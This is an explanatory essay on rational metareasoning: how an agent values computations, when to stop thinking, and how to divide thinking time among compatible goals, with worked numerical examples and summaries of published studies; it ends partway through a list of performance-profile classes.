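# Dividing thinking time among goals by the value of computation

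## Thinking time as a resource that goals share

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide what to think about, and when to stop thinking and act. It began in decision theory and spread through artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and psychologists now use it to explain how people spend mental effort. Much of its mathematics is about an agent that faces a single decision. An agent with several goals must also decide how to divide its thinking time among them, since time spent on one goal is unavailable for the others.

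A woman has a free hour on a Sunday evening. By morning she must tell a landlord which of his two flats she will rent. She also owes her opponent a move in an email chess game, and she wants to work out what to plant on her allotment this spring. She can achieve all three goals, because her choice in one doesn't affect the others. The goals compete only for the hour, so she has to decide which one to think about next and when to switch to another.

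Under rational metareasoning, she should give each minute of thinking to the goal she expects it to help most, and stop when no goal would benefit enough to justify the time. This rule is hard to apply because she has to estimate what a thought is worth before having it, and estimating takes time too.

### The basic terms

An *object-level* decision is a choice of action in the world, such as choosing a flat, a move or a packet of seeds. A *metalevel* decision is a choice of which computations to perform before acting, such as whether to work out the bus journey from the second flat or look one move deeper into an exchange of queens. A *computation* is any step of reasoning whose result might affect what the agent does. It need not bring in new facts. The bus timetable may already be on her table, but she does not know how long the journey takes until she adds up the connections. *Selecting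 Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this by treating each computation as a random variable. The agent has only probabilities for the result until she performs the computation, and she then uses the result to revise her estimate of how good each action would be.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a medical case that involves both an object-level and a metalevel choice. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and she may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. The object-level choice is whether an automated assistant should recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. An unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while respiratory failure without one carries a high risk of cardiac arrest. The program is still computing the probability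 of respiratory failure from her symptoms, so the metalevel choice is whether to make a recommendation now, using the current estimate, or to keep computing while her condition may be getting worse.

To compare such choices the theory needs a measure of how good outcomes are. *Utility* is a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

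$$EU(a) = \sum_x p(x \mid a)\,u(x)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the patient's outcome has a utility of 100 if she is not in respiratory failure and goes without a ventilator, 70 if she is not in failure but gets one, 60 if she is in failure and gets one in time, and 0 if she is in failure and goes without. If the probability of failure is *p*, using the ventilator has an expected utility of 60*p* + 70(1 − *p*), and not using it has an expected utility of 100(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 1/3, so the assistant should recommend the ventilator whenever its estimate of *p* is above one third. More computing could easily move an estimate of 0.35 below one third but is much less likely to move an estimate of 0.95 that far, so the case for acting at once is stronger at 0.95.

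An agent has utilities of this kind only if her preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists: she can rank any two gambles, her rankings never run in a circle, no outcome is infinitely better than another, and mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged. The first condition is demanding for someone who has to compare things as different as a lease and a row of beans.

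The woman's three goals are *compatible*, meaning that achieving one does not hinder another, although all three need some of the same limited thinking time. If she wanted both flats but could afford only one, her goals would conflict in the ordinary sense, and more thinking time would not resolve the conflict.

Compatible goals still compete for thinking time. The *opportunity cost* of thinking time is the expected utility that the same time would have produced in its best other use. Suppose ten minutes of thought would raise her expected utility by 6 if spent on the flats, 4 on the chess, and 1 on the allotment. The opportunity cost of thinking about the flats is then 4, the value of the chess alone, because she could not spend the same ten minutes on both the chess and the allotment. She should therefore start with the flats. Once she has worked out the bus journeys, another ten minutes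 on the flats might add only 2, and she should then switch to the chess.

The allotment, at 1, may never get any thinking time. If every Sunday brings a new decision worth more thought than the beans, the planting plan will keep being put off. Computer scientists call it *starvation* when a low-priority job never runs because higher-priority jobs keep arriving. Starvation is not always a mistake. If ten minutes on the allotment really is the least valuable use of each Sunday, the rule implies leaving it alone. But the value of thinking about it can change with time, and by the end of April a bed without a plan may mean a lost season.

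A fixed list of three goals is also a simplification. An *open-ended agent* keeps acquiring or inventing goals and has no final task. The woman is open-ended, since by the summer she may be learning Portuguese, which was on none of her lists in March, whereas a program that plays one game of chess finishes its work when the game ends. Standard decision theory handles open-ended agents badly because it assumes that the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the choices ahead. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) drops that assumption. A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events, and Hammond considers trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model accurately in full detail beforehand. He draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of entrepreneurs, who create possibilities that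 were missing from everyone's model.

### How long, which problem, which goals

Three decisions are easy to confuse: how long to think about one problem, which problem to think about, and which goals to have.

Theorists have most fully worked out the case of an agent deciding how long to think about one problem. In the model of Hay and colleagues, the agent must pick one of several options. It can first perform computations at a fixed cost *c* each, and it tries to maximise the expected utility of the option it picks, minus the total cost of computing. The model takes *c* as given, and Hay and colleagues acknowledge that keeping it fixed is a simplification. For the woman with three goals, the *c* of a minute spent on the flats is mostly the good that the minute would have done for her chess or her allotment. That depends on how far she has got with those other goals, so she cannot decide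 how long to think about the flats without also deciding which problem deserves her attention.

Choosing between problems looks very like choosing which option to examine within a single problem, and the resemblance can mislead. She will rent only one flat. Thinking about the less promising flat pays only if it might overtake the other, or if she is unsure enough of both that a surprise could reverse their order. Between compatible goals there is no such contest, because she will rent a flat *and* make a move *and* plant something. Write $\mu_i$ for the expected utility of option *i* after the thinking she has done so far. In a single decision she ends up with the best option,

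$$\max_i \mu_i,$$

whereas with several compatible goals *g*, each with its own options, she ends up with the sum

$$\sum_g \max_i \mu_{g,i},$$

provided that the utilities of different goals can sensibly be added. An improvement to any one of the goals then counts in full, whatever happens to the rest. A result about choosing among the options in one decision therefore does not carry over automatically to choosing among goals.

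Rational metareasoning mostly takes goals as given, and choosing them is a separate problem. How much a goal matters is also different from how much it benefits from thought. Taking a daily heart tablet may matter far more to her than a chess game, yet it needs no thought because there is nothing left to work out. A hard chess position may benefit from an hour of analysis even though it matters very little. So she would be wrong to drop a goal just because a rule for dividing thinking time never gives it any. Thinking about one goal sometimes produces another, so choosing goals and dividing thinking time among them are not fully separate, but the mathematics usually treats them as if they were.

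### Where the idea comes from

The idea began with the decision analyst Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of information value, which gives the amount a decision maker should be willing to pay to learn an uncertain fact before choosing. That amount is what she can expect if she chooses after learning the fact, minus what she can expect if she chooses now. Two years later, *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (Matheson, 1968) applied the same reasoning to calculation. Its method first sets out the primary decision, then treats each possible way of analysing it as a purchase with a price and an expected improvement in the decision. The options range from clairvoyance, an imaginary procedure that reveals the unknown quantities, to Monte Carlo analysis, which estimates them from many random trials. In the paper's worked example, a bidder can use the method to find out beforehand whether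 analysing a contract would cost more than it could save.

In the same year the British statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using expected improvement to control search in chess, so that a program would examine the lines of play most likely to lead it to a better move. He also introduced the term *Type II rationality* for behaviour that takes into account the time and effort of reasoning. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort that takes. Horvitz and colleagues date the distinction to 1952, while Hay and colleagues place the term after the chess proposal. Good was certainly concerned with the time and effort of reasoning before he made that proposal. He had already observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply in *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper that began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society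 in September 1951 and was reprinted in 1992. Researchers in artificial intelligence began working on the subject in the late 1980s, when probability and decision theory were becoming more influential in their field. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied planning with anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever someone interrupts them. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues worked on sorting, search and medical inference. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald wrote the metalevel problem as a sequence of decisions, with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal, and used it to guide a program that played Othello.

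### If thinking cost nothing

Ordinary decision theory has no place for any of this, because it assumes an agent who already knows everything that follows logically from what she knows. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms rely on that assumption, gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes the digit, so to comply fully with the theory she must compute it, even if the computation costs more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to him, called the difficulty "entirely general". It also arises with the woman's timetable, since the length of the journey follows from what she has in front of her, but she still does not know it.

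If thinking took no time, an agent would not need to divide it among her goals. A computation either leaves her choice unchanged or leads her to switch to an option she now rates more highly, so by her own estimates she could not expect to lose by performing it. She should therefore perform every computation that might be relevant to any of her goals, in any order.

"Free" must also mean instantaneous. Horvitz and colleagues define the value of having the complete answer at once, which is an upper limit on what any real computation of that answer could be worth. If a machine charged nothing but needed the whole night for each problem, the woman would still have to choose which problem to run, because her landlord expects a reply in the morning. Faster machines reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality", observed that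 working out chess completely would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. His remedy was satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Some claims about dividing thinking time can be proved. Hay and colleagues, for example, prove that an agent following the best policy in their model will, with probability one, eventually stop computing and act. The result holds for any agent that fits the model, but no proof can establish whether a given agent fits it. Researchers address that question largely through conceptual argument. Savage's example of the digit of π and Hammond's example of growing trees use no data, but each identifies an assumption that real agents break.

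Simulations help when the best policy is too hard to derive. A researcher defines a population of problems, tests several rules on them, and compares the scores. The results hold for similar problems but may not hold for others.

Evidence about people comes from experiments and records of ordinary behaviour. Russek and colleagues measured thinking time in over 12 million online chess games and found that players thought longer in positions where additional computation was more beneficial. This pattern was stronger among better players. The study is good evidence that people respond to the value of thinking within one game, but it doesn't show how they would divide their time between separate goals, such as playing chess and thinking about a lease.

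Working systems test the theory in a different way, because deciding what to compute uses some of the time available for computing. Russell and Wefald's Othello program gave encouraging results under this constraint, and Hay and colleagues later reported that their rules for choosing simulations did better in Go than rules borrowed from the theory of multi-armed bandits. Both programs had only one goal, which was to win the current game.

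## The value of a single computation and when to stop

The woman with a free hour cannot rank ten minutes on the flats above ten minutes on the chess without putting a value on thoughts she has not had yet. Russell and Wefald's method starts from the agent's *default action*, the one it would take if it had to act now.

### The formula

Write $\alpha$ for the default action, $S$ for a computation, and $\alpha_S$ for the action the agent prefers once it has the result. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), give Russell and Wefald's value of $S$ as

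$$V(S) = U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha) - TC(|S|).$$

Here $U(\alpha_S)$ is the utility of the action the agent ends up taking, and $U(\alpha)$ is the utility of the action it would have taken without further thought. The difference is the benefit of the computation. The computation takes time $|S|$, which the function $TC$ converts into the utility the agent loses by acting later.

The agent cannot know $\alpha_S$ in advance, so it has to average over the possible results. If the computation will leave it with new estimates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for its $n$ options, the expected value of the computation, or VOC, is

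$$VOC(S) = E\left[\max_i u_i\right] - E[u_\alpha] - TC(|S|).$$

The default has a new estimate here, $u_\alpha$, because the computation may be about the default. Learning that the default is worse than it looked can be as useful as learning that an alternative is better.

Subtracting one cost of time is correct only if delay harms every option equally. Suppose the landlord may let the second flat to someone else overnight, while the first will stay free. An hour's delay then harms the second option more than the first, so the woman would have to subtract a separate cost of time from each before comparing them.

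Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats. The first is certain to be worth 10 to her, and she estimates the second at 8. Working out the bus journey would show that the second is worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability, and would take time worth 1. She would choose the second flat if it is worth 14 and keep the first if it is not, so she can expect 12 on average. The value of computation (VOC) is 12 − 10 − 1 = +1, so she should work out the journey.

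Now suppose the sure option is worth 100 and the rival 50, and a computation that again takes time worth 1 would show that the rival is worth either 90 or 10. She would keep the sure option either way, so the VOC is 100 − 100 − 1 = −1. The stakes are ten times as high as with the flats, and the computation would tell her far more about the rival, but it still isn't worth doing. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to spend time thinking about a goal.

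### Thinking as a series of decisions

In both cases the woman acts as soon as she has the result. But often a computation is only one step towards a decision. After she has worked out the bus journey, she may want to add up the heating bills before she decides. Schut and Wooldridge call such a computation *partial*. Its value is an average over everything the agent might go on to compute, so it depends on how the agent will choose its later computations.

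Hay and colleagues make this precise by treating deliberation as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a series of choices in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the present choice. Their metalevel decision process has these parts:

- The *belief state* $s$ records the results of all computations so far, and it determines the current estimate $\mu_i(s)$ of each option.
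- The actions are the computations still available, plus one further action, which is to stop.
- Each computation leads to a new belief state, with whatever probability the agent's present beliefs give to that result.
- Each computation earns a reward of −*c*. Stopping earns $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, the estimated utility of the best option, and ends the process.

An agent that follows a policy $\pi$ and performs $N$ computations before it stops can therefore expect

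$$V^{\pi}(s) = E^{\pi}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right],$$

where $S_N$ is the belief state in which it stops.

A belief state can be very simple. Suppose a program simulates games to estimate how often a certain move wins, and initially assigns equal probability to every winning frequency. It only needs to store the number of wins and losses for that move. After three wins and one loss, its estimate of the winning frequency is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds, which is also the probability it assigns to winning the next simulation.

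*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) uses this process to define the value of computation (VOC) as the expected improvement from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Stopping has a VOC of zero, so the ideal agent keeps performing the computation with the highest VOC and acts when none is positive. The definition is exact but hard to use, because the agent has to solve the whole process to find the best continuation.

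### Russell and Wefald's shortcuts

Russell and Wefald made the problem manageable with three simplifications. A *meta-greedy* agent compares single computations rather than sequences of them. Under the *single-step assumption*, it values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. *Subtree independence* means that each computation changes the estimate of only one option, so examining one chess move doesn't change the estimates of the others.

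With these simplifications the expected benefit of examining a rival is a single integral. If the default is worth $m$, and $p(x)$ is the probability density of the rival's new estimate, the benefit is

$$\int_m^{\infty} (x - m)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Only results above $m$ contribute, each in proportion to how far it exceeds $m$. For the flats, the same calculation gives ½ × (14 − 10) = 2, and the woman then subtracts the cost of 1.

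Russell applied this integral to Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990, online since 2013). His program ignores any position whose value could not change the choice of move, such as the rival at 50. It played eight games against alpha-beta search, the usual method for such games, set to look six moves ahead. Both programs used the same evaluation function. Russell's program won six games and examined 76,371 positions, while its opponent examined 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but luck probably doesn't explain a sixtyfold difference in positions examined. The count leaves out the time Russell's program spent choosing which positions to examine.

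### Why one step is too few

An agent that makes the single-step assumption follows a *myopic policy*. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption does not hold in general, though their Othello program relied on it and beat alpha-beta search.

Suppose the sure option is worth 10 and the rival is estimated at 8. Each of two available computations takes time worth 0.05 and will move the rival's estimate up or down by 1.5 with equal probability. After one computation, the estimate will be 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so one computation cannot change the choice, and its myopic value is −0.05. A myopic agent therefore takes the 10 without computing.

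A better plan is to perform one computation and go on only if the result is good. Half the time the rival falls to 6.5, and the agent gives up, having spent 0.05. The other half of the time it rises to 9.5, and the second computation takes it to 11 or back to 8. At that point the agent can expect (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5, a gain of 0.5 for another 0.05. The whole plan is worth

$$-0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.05) = +0.175.$$

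A myopic agent would perform the second computation if it found the rival at 9.5, but it never gets that far because it doesn't consider the first one worth the time.

Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic policy is optimal when each further computation improves the decision less than the one before. In this example the first computation doesn't improve the decision at all, but the second does. Many goals that need sustained thought are like this. On the allotment, the woman may first have to work out which beds had beans last year, which doesn't help her decide until she compares it with what she wants to grow now. If she is myopic, she puts a negative value on that first step and never takes it.

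Within a single decision, this kind of neglect can end by itself. Suppose a second look at the option worth 10 shows that it is worth only 9. One computation could then raise the rival at 8 above it, so a myopic agent will examine the rival. Thinking about one goal does not help a compatible goal in this way. Whatever the woman discovers about the flats, the first step on the allotment still has a negative myopic value, so she will skip it even on a Sunday with hours to spare and nothing else to think about. This can look like starvation from outside, although the allotment has not lost time to any other goal.

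One partial remedy is to value a block of thinking as a unit. If the agent commits to both computations, it has a one in four chance of gaining 1, so after subtracting 0.10 for the computations, the block is worth +0.15. The agent therefore starts thinking, but it loses the 0.025 it could have saved, on average, by stopping after a bad first result.

### How long the best policy goes on

If stopping too early is a mistake, an agent also needs some idea of how much thought could be too much. Hay and colleagues prove a limit. The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning the true utility of every option before choosing. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the cost of one computation:

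$$E[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(E\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\right).$$

An agent can always stop at once and receive $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, so the best policy must do at least as well after subtracting $c$ for each computation. Computation cannot raise the expected utility of the final choice above what perfect information would give. The expected total subtracted, $c\,E[N]$, therefore cannot exceed the value of perfect information.

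In the two-computation example, perfect information is worth 0.25 and each computation lowers utility by 0.05, so the limit is five computations, though the best plan uses only 1.5 on average. The rival to the sure 100 would turn out to be worth either 90 or 10, so perfect information about it is worth nothing and the limit is zero. If the woman can estimate what complete knowledge about a goal would be worth, she could use the limit to rule the goal out without planning in detail how to think about it. Hay and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling extends this to any goal whose best and worst outcomes are finite, but the limit can fail for a goal whose possible worth has no upper bound.

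The limit applies only to the average number of computations. On a particular occasion, the best policy may continue for any length of time, as Hay and colleagues show with a choice between two options. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent initially considers these equally probable. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.006, the best policy is to continue until one count is two ahead of the other. When the counts are level, the next two simulations will be one success and one failure, making them level again, with probability 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9 (Hay and colleagues print one third). The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, well within the limit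 of about 14, and the chance that the counts are still level after twenty is about 3 in 10,000, but the agent is not certain to have stopped after any fixed number of simulations.

The myopic policy would stop after a single simulation here, because with a lead of one, no single further result can reverse the choice. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy computes, the optimal policy does too, so the myopic policy can err only by stopping too early. This holds because the optimal policy could also perform one computation and then act, and if that plan beats stopping immediately, stopping cannot be optimal. A positive myopic value is therefore a safe reason to keep thinking about a decision, but further computation may still be worthwhile when the value is negative.

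Hay and colleagues also prove that stopping is safe if the myopic policy would stop in the present belief state and in every belief state that further computing could lead to. The two-computation example does not meet this condition at 9.5. The condition eventually holds when an agent compares an option of known value with one whose success rate could initially be anything from 0 to 1, because each new simulation shifts the estimate less than the last. With utilities between 0 and 1, the best policy in this case never performs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if *c*, the cost of each simulation, is 0.01.

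### Looking further along one option

Hay and colleagues propose a *blinkered* policy to avoid the myopic policy's worst errors. For each option, the agent finds the best plan that uses any number of computations, but only about that option, while holding the best alternative at its current estimate. It then starts on the option whose plan is worth most. The calculation must include the alternative because, in another of their examples, changing only the alternative's value reverses which option is worth examining.

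The blinkered policy finds the plan worth +0.175 because both computations in that plan concern the rival. It misses plans that need a little thought about each of two options. Suppose the option worth 10 is now uncertain. One computation would move its value up or down by 1.5, and another would do the same for the rival at 8. The two computations together change the choice if the favourite falls to 8.5 and the rival rises to 9.5, and the best plan is again worth +0.175. A blinkered agent stops at once, because neither computation can change the choice alone.

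That weakness matters less between compatible goals, whose utilities add up, than within one decision, where information about two options can matter jointly. If each computation reduced utility by a fixed amount and there were no deadline, the woman could plan her thinking about each goal separately without losing any utility.

In tests with 25 options and a wide range of penalties per computation, the blinkered policy lost less utility than any other rule Hay and colleagues tried. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, so lowering the penalty stopped helping it.

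In Go, a program can save simulations for later moves, so running one now also means giving up the value of having one more later. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate that value accurately, so they tried a range of fixed values and kept one that worked. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, their program won 64% of its games against a version that chose simulations by a standard rule from bandit theory. They had chosen the fixed value by testing it in such games, so the 64% may be somewhat too high.

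### Learning what a computation is worth

The blinkered policy takes longer to work out as problems grow, and it does not apply directly to planning, where one computation may bear on several plans at once. Callaway and colleagues instead let a program learn to estimate the VOC from experience. Their method, *Bayesian metalevel policy search*, relies on the fact that the improvement from a computation and its best continuation usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit of that computation alone, and the value of perfect information. The program estimates the VOC as a weighted mixture,

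$$\widehat{VOC} = w_1\,VOI_1 + w_2\,VPI + w_3\,VPI_{sub} - w_4\,cost,$$

where $VOI_1$ is the myopic benefit before cost, $VPI$ is the value of perfect information about everything, and $VPI_{sub}$ is its value for the facts that this computation concerns. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because the agent may have to pay for later computations too. The program tries out different weights on many practice problems and keeps those that earn most after costs.

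Callaway and colleagues first tested it on when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the optimum and on average 20.3% above the myopic policy. They then gave it choices among two to five options, and after that the harder task of planning a route through a branching tree. These are the average scores after computing costs, with the planning scores given per step of the route:

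| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow to compute for large trees |
| Learned by Callaway and colleagues' method | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 (a version extended to trees) |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

For choosing an option, the learned and blinkered policies perform almost equally well, and most of the gain over the myopic policy comes from looking beyond the next computation. The learned policy has an advantage in planning, where it reached 98.4% of the optimum on trees small enough to solve exactly. All of these problems are artificial, and the program has a correct model of what each computation might reveal. Callaway and colleagues name the need for such a model as a limitation.

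### Thinking that can wait until later

An agent that takes several actions in turn can also think between them. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. You choose a room and then open one box. The rooms are equally good if you must pick the box blindly, but the room with five is better if you can look inside all the boxes after entering. For example, if each box holds 0 or 100 with equal probability, a blind pick is worth 50 on average in either room. If you can look first, the average rises to 75 in the small room and about 97 in the large one.

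The *static value* of an action assumes no further computing after it, and the *dynamic value* assumes that the agent will have resolved every remaining uncertainty by the time it makes its later choices. With *x* standing for the values of the later options, in the simplest case

$$\text{static} = \max_x E[x], \qquad \text{dynamic} = E\left[\max_x x\right].$$

An agent that will do some more thinking, but not an unlimited amount, should put the action's value somewhere between the two.

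Sezener and Dayan use these values to correct a fault in the usual VOC formula. When an agent values actions statically, the formula assigns a computation value only if it might change the *next* action. A chess player who is sure of her next move may still benefit from working out how to follow it up, but under the usual formula she can end up stopping before she does. Sezener and Dayan compare the best value after the computation with the best value before it, so an improvement to the follow-up counts. In the two-computation example, their method still assigns no value to a computation about the rival at 8, because it considers computations one at a time and there is only one action to take.

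Sezener and Dayan tested both values on peg solitaire, using a small board with nine pegs. Choosing computations by static value left the fewest pegs when the computing budget was small. With large budgets, choosing by dynamic value did as well as the best established method. The small-budget result makes sense, because an agent with little computing left should not value actions as though it will soon know everything. Sezener and Dayan add that their calculations take a lot of computing and may be worthwhile only when each simulation does too.

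Callaway and colleagues counted that kind of overhead in another test, the one most like the woman's Sunday evening. An emergency manager has 24 hours before a tornado arrives and must decide, for each of 10 or 30 cities, whether to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits. Her decision about one city does not restrict the others, so the cities are compatible goals that share one supercomputer's time.

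At the start, each city has a 10% chance of serious damage. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of 2 and evacuating it costs 1, so the default is to evacuate. One simulation that shows no damage lowers the chance to 5% and the expected cost of leaving the city alone to 1, which only matches the cost of evacuating. The first simulation for any city therefore has a myopic value of zero, and a manager who looked only one step ahead would not run it. A second simulation that shows no damage would lower the expected cost to 0.67, making it better to leave the city alone.

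The learned policy did better than dividing simulations evenly among the cities, for every simulation length from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10. Choosing a simulation took a few milliseconds, and even when Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the manager lost at most one simulation over the whole day. An even split is an easy baseline to beat, and the scenario is hypothetical, but the test shows a program dividing its computing among separate decisions and gaining more than it loses by working out the division.

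## Dividing time among goals whose returns are known

The emergency manager's program had to estimate the value of each simulation before running it. If she already knew how much each further hour of computing would improve her decision about each city, on average, she would only have to divide the hours among the cities to maximize the total gain. Much of the early work on agents with several goals assumes this kind of knowledge.

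### Procedures that an agent can stop early

An *anytime algorithm* is a procedure that an agent can interrupt at any moment to get an answer, which tends to be better the longer the procedure has run. The name comes from Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), which also requires that the agent can suspend the procedure and resume it later with almost no overhead. For example, a chess program that searches one move deeper in each round can always return the best move from its last completed round.

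A *contract algorithm* must know its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if the agent stops it earlier. In *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, Zilberstein (1994) notes that contract algorithms are easier to build, and that a general construction makes any of them interruptible at a small, constant penalty. One way is to run the algorithm for one minute, then restart it for two, four and eight minutes, always keeping the latest finished answer. If something interrupts the agent just before the eight-minute run ends, it has used almost 15 minutes and has the answer from the four-minute run. Once the first run is over, the agent never needs more than four times as long to get the same answer as it would if it had known its time from the start.

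A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of time spent. Researchers usually obtain one by running the procedure on many sample problems and averaging the results. Zilberstein distinguishes three kinds of quality: the certainty that an answer is correct, its accuracy, and its level of detail. To compare goals, an agent has to convert all of these into utility, so let $U_g(t)$ be the expected utility of goal *g* after *t* minutes of thought. The slope of this curve, $U_g'(t)$, is the *marginal return*, the rate at which further thought is expected to add utility. The woman with a free hour may know her profile for chess fairly well after hundreds of games, but she probably knows her profile for choosing a flat less well, because she has chosen very few.

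### Equal marginal returns

Suppose she has a fixed time *T* to divide, and goal *g* will matter with probability $p_g$. The landlord, for example, may already have let both flats to someone else. She wants to choose times $t_g$ that maximise

$$\sum_g p_g\,U_g(t_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g t_g = T,\; t_g \ge 0.$$

If the last minute she planned to spend on the flats would add 3, and one more minute on the chess would add 7, she can gain 4 by moving a minute from the flats to the chess. She should go on moving time in this way until no transfer helps. If she can divide time as finely as she likes, this happens when

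$$p_g\,U_g'(t_g) = \lambda \;\text{ for every goal that gets time}, \qquad p_g\,U_g'(0) \le \lambda \;\text{ for every goal that gets none.}$$

The marginal return $\lambda$ is the same for all the goals she serves, and it is also the rate at which her best possible total would rise with extra time. A moment spent on one of these goals could have gained utility at the rate $\lambda$ on another, so $\lambda$ is the opportunity cost of thinking time. If thinking also takes away something outside these goals, such as sleep, she should stop once $\lambda$ has fallen to the rate at which she loses utility from that.

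Equal marginal returns rarely mean equal time. Zilberstein works out the division for a system that first diagnoses a fault and then treats it, assuming that the qualities of the two results simply add up. After time *t* the two procedures have reached qualities of $1 - e^{-r_1 t}$ and $1 - e^{-r_2 t}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how fast each one improves. Setting the two slopes equal gives the first procedure

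$$t_1 = \frac{\ln r_1 - \ln r_2 + r_2 T}{r_1 + r_2},$$

and the second gets the rest. If $r_1$ is 2 and $r_2$ is 1, three minutes divide into about 1.23 for the faster procedure and 1.77 for the slower, and another minute would then add utility at a rate of about 0.17 in either. With only 0.3 of a minute, the formula would give the faster procedure 0.33, which is more than there is. In that case the faster one should get all the time, because its slope is still above 1 at the end, and the slower one never offers more than 1. So the procedure that improves faster gets everything when time is very short and less than half when there is plenty.

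The same reasoning applies when time is divided into whole minutes. The figures in this table are invented, and each entry is the utility that one more minute would add to a goal, already weighted by the probability that the goal will matter.

| Goal | 1st minute | 2nd minute | 3rd minute | 4th minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the flats) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B (the chess) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| C (the allotment) | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

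Ignoring the allotment for now, suppose she always serves the goal with the highest next gain. She thinks about A, B, B, A, A and B in the first six minutes, and her total rises to 10, 18, 25, 31, 34 and 36. No other division gives a higher total for any number of minutes. Each goal's gains fall as she goes on, so she never has to accept a small gain to reach a larger one, and she collects the largest numbers in the two rows. If she learned that the flats were only half as likely to still be available as she had assumed, row A would become 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and she would start with two minutes of chess.

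### A goal that is slow to start

The allotment is different because she needs two minutes to work out which beds had beans last year, and she arrives at a plan only in the third. Those three minutes have to come from the flats and the chess. If she has five minutes in all, they would have added 7, 6 and 3 there, a total of 16. The plan is worth 15, so C rightly gets no time, and she ends up with 34 instead of 33. With six minutes, the three she gives up are worth only 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, so she should work on C, for a total of 40 instead of 36. With seven minutes, they are worth 6, and she can get 46.

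But if she always chooses the highest next gain, she never starts on the allotment, because its next gain is 0 and the flats and the chess offer at least 1 until the eighth minute. After seven minutes she has 37, when she could have had 46. This is a harmful kind of starvation, and it has the same cause as the myopic policy's mistakes within a single decision.

Meeting the condition of equal marginal returns does not ensure that she finds the best division either. A division that gives C no time can meet it, because C's marginal return at zero minutes is below $\lambda$. The condition guarantees the best division only if every goal has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further moment of thought adds no more than the one before.

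*Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) proposes an approximate remedy for a slow start, which is to merge a stretch of rising returns into one longer stretch with the average rate. Row C then becomes 5, 5, 5, and the woman thinks about A, B, B and A before spending three minutes on C. This gives her 46, the best possible total, if she has seven minutes, but only 31 if she has six, because she runs out of time one minute before the plan is ready. In that case she would have done better to ignore the allotment. Before relying on an average, she has to check that she has time to finish the whole stretch.

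### Deadlines

So far all the goals have shared one stopping time. Dean and Boddy studied goals with separate deadlines, using the example of a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides the start of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot may have several objects in view at once, and must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly.

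How the robot should divide its time depends on the shape of the performance profiles. Dean and Boddy describe five classes:

- *Monotonic improvement*: more thinking never makes the answer worse. This class includes the other four.
- *One-shot improvement*: thinking achieves nothing until a certain time, after which the answer has its full value. The allotment is an example.
- *Linear improvement without limit*: every minute adds the same amount, however long the robot has been thinking.
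- *Linear improvement with a limit*: every minute adds the same amount until the answer is as good as it can get.
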